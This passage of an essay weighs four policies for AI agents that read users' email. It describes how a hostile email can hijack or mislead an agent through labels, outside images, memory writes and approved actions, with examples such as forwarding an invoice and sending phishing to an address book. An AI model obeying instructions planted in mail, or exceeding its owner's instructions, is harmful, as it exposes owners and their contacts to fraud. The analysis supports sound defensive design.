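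Automatic reading also takes away a chance to refuse, which people used when they deleted the Melissa virus unread. The owner of a dot can still refuse to send an invoice, but may have had the last chance to refuse the reading months earlier, when they connected the mailbox. OpenAI tells owners of dots that they are always in control. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examines early versions of that claim and warns that the companies and the data they collect could become targets.

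The value of letting people see a message before the agent reads it depends on how well they judge what is safe to open and what the agent can do before they look. Many people open things they shouldn't. If the agent can only label messages, people lose little besides privacy by looking afterwards, but if it can make payments or send messages, they may not find out until the harm is done.

Some security experts won't use these agents for mail at all. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, Hed Kovetz says that help with email and bills is tempting, but does not trust Muse or Dots with such access. Kovetz believes the companies rushed the agents to market, and fears that outsiders could exploit them and that the agents could exceed their instructions. Only the first fear depends on strangers' content. Kovetz's judgement is informed, but it isn't evidence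 of how often either problem occurs.

### Four policies

| Policy | Who gains | Who bears the loss | What a hostile email can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic reading | Likely targets of attacks; correspondents who want privacy | Owners who miss deadlines and warnings | Nothing through the agent until the owner makes a request |
| Labels and summaries only | Busy owners; people at risk of fraud | Owners who trust a false summary; correspondents | Mislead the owner |
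| Approval for actions | Owners who want drafts and bookings; vendors | Mainly owners who approve a harmful action | Get a harmful action approved |
| Full automatic action | Owners with urgent or routine work; vendors | Owners, their contacts and their employers | Use any permission the agent has |

The first policy has to exempt spam and malware filters, or it would do more harm than good. With that exemption, it suits a journalist or activist who expects to be a target and can do without reminders. Other users would miss messages because of it.

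An agent that can only label and summarise still provides most of the benefit of triage and fraud warnings. Its owner can still be harmed by believing a summary that a stranger has influenced, as in the phishing campaign that Barracuda described in October. The restriction also has to prevent the agent from loading outside pictures, searching the web, or writing to a memory that a more powerful agent uses later, because any of these could let a hostile email do more than mislead the owner. Correspondents lose some privacy under this policy and have no say in it.

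Google and OpenAI mostly follow the third policy. This benefits vendors, who can sell an agent that acts while leaving the final decision, and probably much of the blame, with the owner. The experiments on approval suggest that owners will approve many harmful actions. OpenAI's approval card describes the app and the proposed action, but people in Hossain and colleagues' study made better decisions when they also saw their original instruction and the history.

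How much approvals help depends on which actions need them. The October invoice email asked an agent only to forward an invoice to a colleague. Google's rule about sending messages should require approval for that, but a rule that exempts low-risk actions might not. OpenAI is stricter about trades in financial assets made through plugins. The user has to confirm each trade in the financial provider's own system, whatever permissions they have saved. These approvals are probably rare enough for people to take them seriously.

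Letting an agent act fully automatically saves its owner the most time, but the resulting losses also spread the furthest. If a hijacked agent sends phishing messages to everyone in its owner's address book, the victims are people who never chose to use it. Fowler argues that people who let agents run their email should bear some responsibility for the consequences, but an individual may be unable to pay for a large loss. OpenAI offers an "Allow all actions" setting for some apps and accounts, but warns that it carries elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide choices.

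Even small chores can involve a stranger's content. Google suggests using Spark to unsubscribe from email lists, which may mean following a link from the sender. Archiving a newsletter is safer to automate, because the owner can find it again.

An owner can use more than one policy. ChatGPT permissions can differ between two accounts connected to the same app, so an owner could let the agent act on a mailbox that receives almost only receipts and require approval for one that receives password resets.
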